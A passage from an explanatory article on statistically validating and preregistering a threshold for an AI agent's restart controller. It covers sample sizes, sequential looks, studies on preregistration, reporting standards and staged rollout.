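where 10.5 is (1.96 + 1.28)². The earlier formula for restarts promised a gain of 15 points at a threshold of 0.6, but it used the optimistic accuracy from the sweep and treated all runs as attempts at one task. The team therefore plans for a gain of 10 points over no controller and 5 over the fixed rule, and assumes that outcomes differ on 30% of tasks. The superiority test then needs 305 tasks and the non-inferiority test 313, so the team registers 320. Each test has about a 90% chance of passing, which makes the chance of passing both at least 80%. No correction for testing twice is necessary,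 because the controller has to pass both tests.

These numbers are sensitive to the assumptions. If the controller were only as good as the fixed rule, showing non-inferiority would take about 1,260 tasks. If outcomes differed on half of the tasks, the original two tests would need about 520 tasks.

A team that cares only about the comparison with no controller can use fewer runs by ignoring a random half of the alarms. In the earlier example of this method, where the alarm sounds in half of all runs, the team needs about 105 flagged runs where the alarm is acted on and 105 where it is ignored, or 420 runs in total. The paired design needs 610 runs to detect the same overall gain of 10 points.

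### Looking at the results early

Suppose the controller makes no difference, and the team computes a 95% interval at several equally spaced points, stopping as soon as one excludes zero. Each additional interval raises the probability of a false positive.

| Number of looks | Chance that at least one interval excludes zero |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

The error grows more slowly than 5% per look because later looks reuse the earlier data. With unlimited looks, it eventually reaches 100%.

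A sequential rule requires stronger evidence at each look so that repeated looks don't raise the chance of a false result. The team uses O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 scheme. For two equally spaced looks, it widens the interval from 1.96 standard errors to 2.80 at the interim analysis and 1.98 at the end. This keeps the chance of a false result over both looks at 5%, and the final test loses almost no power. The team may also stop at any time if the controller is doing harm. This needs no statistical adjustment because it can only reduce the chance of a false pass.

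If the team wants to check after every task, it can use a betting rule like the one the frozen referee applied to investment factors. The rule starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and ignores tasks on which the controller and the no-controller attempt had the same outcome. The capital grows by a third when only the controller succeeded and shrinks by a third when only the other attempt succeeded. If the controller has no advantage, the chance that the capital ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%.

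Under the team's assumptions, the controller wins two thirds of the disagreements. The logarithm of the capital then rises by an average of

(2/3)·ln(4/3) + (1/3)·ln(2/3) ≈ 0.057

per disagreement. Reaching 40 takes about 65 disagreements, or 220 tasks. A good controller often passes early, but its chance of passing this comparison within 320 tasks falls from about 90% to roughly 80%.

### Making sure the data are new

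Bug reports that arrive after registration cannot have influenced the threshold. Results on public benchmarks can have, because anyone can run a released model on them in private and register afterwards. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers register the complete analysis and a list of eligible model families, then run the analysis on the first eligible model that comes out.

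The researchers tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, a language model judged whether a person or AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. The researchers assumed people had written all of them. In the other, the model compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time. The researchers tried 11 configurations, which differed in prompt wording, sampling settings and the number of items per request. They counted a configuration as a successful "hack" if it made a model report an effect that wasn't there, and checked whether the same configuration also worked on the next model released.

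| Task | Counts as a hack | Hacks | Failed on the next model | Share of all valid results that count as hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | At least 3% labelled AI | 23 | 17 (74%) | 12% |
| Food diaries | Second day chosen at least 53% of the time | 44 | 32 (73%) | 24% |

The other columns should be read against the last one, which is calculated from the study's full results. In the diary task, 27% of the hacks worked again, only slightly more than the 24% of all results that crossed the line. Picking a configuration because it worked on one model therefore gave almost no advantage on the next, as should happen in a clean test. But the 53% line was very lenient, because a model guessing at random on 100 diary pairs reaches it about 31% of the time. The review task gives more reason for caution, because 26% of hacks worked again, more than twice the overall rate. Some flaws carry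 over between models, so testing on a new model isn't enough to remove them.

The researchers registered their own protocol on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on Grok 4.20. Even if the seven were independent, the 95% interval for that share would run from 49% to 97%. The researchers used five more models released by late May for exploratory follow-ups. Four of the six new models could still be hacked by at least one of the 11 configurations, so waiting for a new model without committing to an analysis would have given little protection.

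The restart team needs a slightly different guarantee. If it intends to deploy the current version of the agent, testing its threshold on new tasks is enough. Registering the threshold for the next version would test whether it carries over between versions, which is harder than necessary. The team can still borrow two details from the registration by Thomas and colleagues, which defined eligible models precisely enough for an outsider to apply the definition and included a rule to abandon a model if more than half of its outputs were invalid.

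### A detector that never fired

In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) preregistered a test of something very close to a controller threshold. A small language model had learned to answer questions about cause and effect, but on some problems it did not use causal information that its activations contained. Xun built a detector that scored each problem and altered the activations when the score reached a threshold of about 0.7. On the validation problems, the detector raised no false alarms.

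On the test problems, the detector fired in about 7% of the cases that needed no help, above the registered limit of 2%, and in none of the 2,400 cases that did need help. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about 0.47, slightly below the 0.5 of a detector that never fires. Only nine of the 40 calibration problems were the kind it was meant to detect.

Xun at first concluded from the failure that the intervention had disturbed the model without helping it, but the log of individual cases showed that the intervention had never taken place. This is why the restart team registers the number of restarts as an outcome. An unchanged overall success rate could mean that restarts are useless or that none happened.

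How Xun handled the next step is also worth copying. Before collecting any data under the new design, Xun registered an amendment that removed the detector and applied the intervention to every problem. The model's bias fell from 0.38 to 0.26, still far from the registered target of 0.08. Xun had specified in the amendment that such a result would cancel a planned follow-up, and cancelled it.

Xun recorded each set of criteria with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file changes. A hash shows that a document is unaltered, but it proves the date only if someone outside the team holds a copy. Xun used MD5, an old method for which people can construct two different files with the same hash. A public registry and a newer method such as SHA-256 would be safer.

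### Reporting a candidate before its test

If the team writes about its sweep before the new runs are in, *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator* (Oikonomou and Raonic, 2026) shows how to label the result. The paper studies programs that look for the equation behind simulated physical data. A fixed verifier checks whether a list of candidate terms can explain the data, and an agent chooses which numerical summary of the data the verifier receives. A public score rewards clear verdicts. When the researchers always picked the summary with the highest score, the verifier wrongly rejected the correct list in all 180 cases in one set.

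After seeing this, they varied two constants in the score over a 17-by-17 grid. The best of the 289 combinations reduced the errors to 13 in 180, or 7%, which still missed their target of 5%. They call the sweep a "retrospective finite sensitivity map, not prospective calibration", and do not present the best combination as a repaired score. The sweep shows that the failure depends heavily on the constants, but not how the best combination would perform on other cases.

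The rule that Oikonomou and Raonic did recommend accepts a verdict only if four summaries agree. They chose it from four candidates on one set of simulations, then confirmed it on 50 random seeds they had held out. It gave 3 wrong verdicts in 1,800, well within the 1% limit they had set beforehand.

The restart team could report its candidate like this: "We tried nine thresholds for one score on 40 recorded runs. The threshold of 0.6 had the highest balanced accuracy on those runs, 0.80. This figure is probably too high, and we have not tested the threshold on other data." If the team also tried other scores, it should say how many.

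Medical standards cover much of this. The STARD checklist by Bossuyt and colleagues calls for researchers to distinguish pre-specified from exploratory cut-offs and to report how they handled missing and indeterminate results, how they determined the sample size, and where readers can find the registration and full protocol. The *QUADAS-2 Evaluation Form*, which is used to judge the risk of bias in studies of medical tests, includes the question, "If a threshold was used, was it pre-specified?" In the version published by NICE, which issues health guidance in England, the answer feeds into a rating of low, high or unclear risk.

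A threshold chosen by a sweep can count as pre-specified if the sweep used other data. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* lists earlier studies among the acceptable sources of pre-specified thresholds, along with clinical practice, guidelines and manufacturers' recommendations. The team's threshold of 0.6 is therefore exploratory for the 40 old runs but pre-specified for the 320 new tasks.

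Published studies often fall well short of these standards. *Procalcitonin for the diagnosis of postoperative bacterial infection after adult cardiac surgery* reviewed 11 studies and rated all of them at high risk of bias on this point, since none had pre-specified a threshold. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 accuracy studies in one radiology journal. Only one gave a registration number, and fewer than a fifth explained their intended sample size.

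### Objections to preregistration

The most fundamental objection to preregistration comes from philosophy of science. Some researchers defend preregistration because it lets others judge how severe a test was. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, replies that this depends on what "severe" means. For Karl Popper, a test is severe if the evidence is much more probable given the hypothesis and background knowledge than given background knowledge alone. This doesn't depend on how the researcher arrived at the hypothesis, so preregistration doesn't help others judge it. For Deborah Mayo, a hypothesis passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. This depends on the whole procedure, including any search through alternatives, so Rubin accepts that preregistration may help here.

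Mayo's sense is the relevant one for a controller threshold. Suppose a team reports a balanced accuracy of 0.60 on 20 runs per class. A useless score reaches this about 13% of the time at a single threshold fixed in advance at its median, but 46% of the time if the team can pick the best threshold. The reported figure is the same in both cases, and Popper's ratio for it does not account for the search. An operator deciding whether to trust the controller therefore needs to know how the team chose the threshold.

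Rubin's other argument is harder to answer. It concerns plans that researchers may depart from for good reasons, which is how many supporters describe preregistration. If researchers may change the analysis in response to the sample, nobody knows how often they would do so over many repetitions, so nobody knows the procedure's error rate. Rubin concludes that such a preregistration makes a test's severity no easier to judge than it would be without one.

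There is good reason to be strict about amendments. Under the restart team's plan, a change made after the team has seen relevant outcomes cannot alter the verdict, so it cannot raise the chance of a false pass. However, some tests will end without a usable result. If the provider withdraws the registered version of the judge halfway through, the team has to call the test inconclusive and start again, even if a substitute seems to behave identically.

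Cost is a more practical worry. The team's plan takes 960 runs, which would cost $18 at the price Jain and Vedam paid for their new attempts, about 2 cents each. For an agent that costs $5 per run, the plan would cost $4,800, plus the price of the judge. Xun's main experiments took 4.22 hours on a single graphics card. Vaccaro's *Preregister Experiments with AI Agents* points out that low cost also makes preregistration more necessary, because cheap experiments with flexible evaluation make it easy to search until something works. The supply of new tasks may be a harder constraint than cost. A team that receives 30 eligible bug reports a day needs 11 days to collect 320.

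The model may be out of date by the time the validation ends. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, someone who registered on a random day would have waited a median of about 10 days for the next eligible model from four companies. A single team doesn't have to adopt every release, though. It can keep the tested agent in service until the new one has passed, and it can register one plan for all future versions, so that each is tested with the same margins and analysis. If versions change faster than the team can test them, the team should report that it has no validated controller.

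### How much testing is enough

Some controllers don't need a full test. If an alarm only sends a message to an engineer, or a restart keeps a copy of the old attempt that the user can recover, a mistake wastes a few minutes and the team can accept a wide margin. Showing non-inferiority to an equally good comparator takes about 1,260 tasks with a margin of 5 points but only about 140 with a margin of 15.

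Average success is a poor criterion for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a customer's data or cancelling a payment, because a few disasters can outweigh many small gains. If 59 independent interventions cause no serious harm, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of interventions do. Lowering that limit to 1% requires 299 harmless interventions. Where even 1% is too much, a test of practical size cannot justify letting the controller act alone, and a person should approve each action.

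### Rollout and retuning

Once the controller passes validation, the team turns it on in stages, for instance for 5% of runs, then 25%, then all of them. The team writes down beforehand which results would make it go back a stage. The early stages have too few runs to confirm the gain in success rate, but they quickly expose gross failures. If the alarm should sound in half of all runs, the chance that it stays silent in ten independent runs is about 1 in 1,000, so the team would notice a detector as inactive as Xun's on the first day.

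Even at full rollout, the team should ignore a random tenth of the alarms so that it can keep checking whether restarts still help. Otherwise, it could not tell from the logs whether a gradual fall in success came from harder tasks or from a threshold that no longer fits.

If someone later sweeps these new logs and finds that 0.5 would have done better than 0.6, then 0.5 is a candidate that needs its own test, as 0.6 was after the first sweep. The success of 0.6 in its test doesn't validate 0.5. The team also needs a new test if it keeps 0.6 but changes the judge's prompt or averages over four turns instead of five, because 0.6 is then a threshold on a different score. The validated threshold can stay in use while the team tests the new one.

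If the team expects to retune every month, it can preregister the retuning procedure itself, such as "on the first of each month, sweep the previous month's uninterrupted runs and adopt the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy". The test then covers several months, and its result applies to the procedure, whichever thresholds it selects. Each month's threshold must be set before that month's runs begin.
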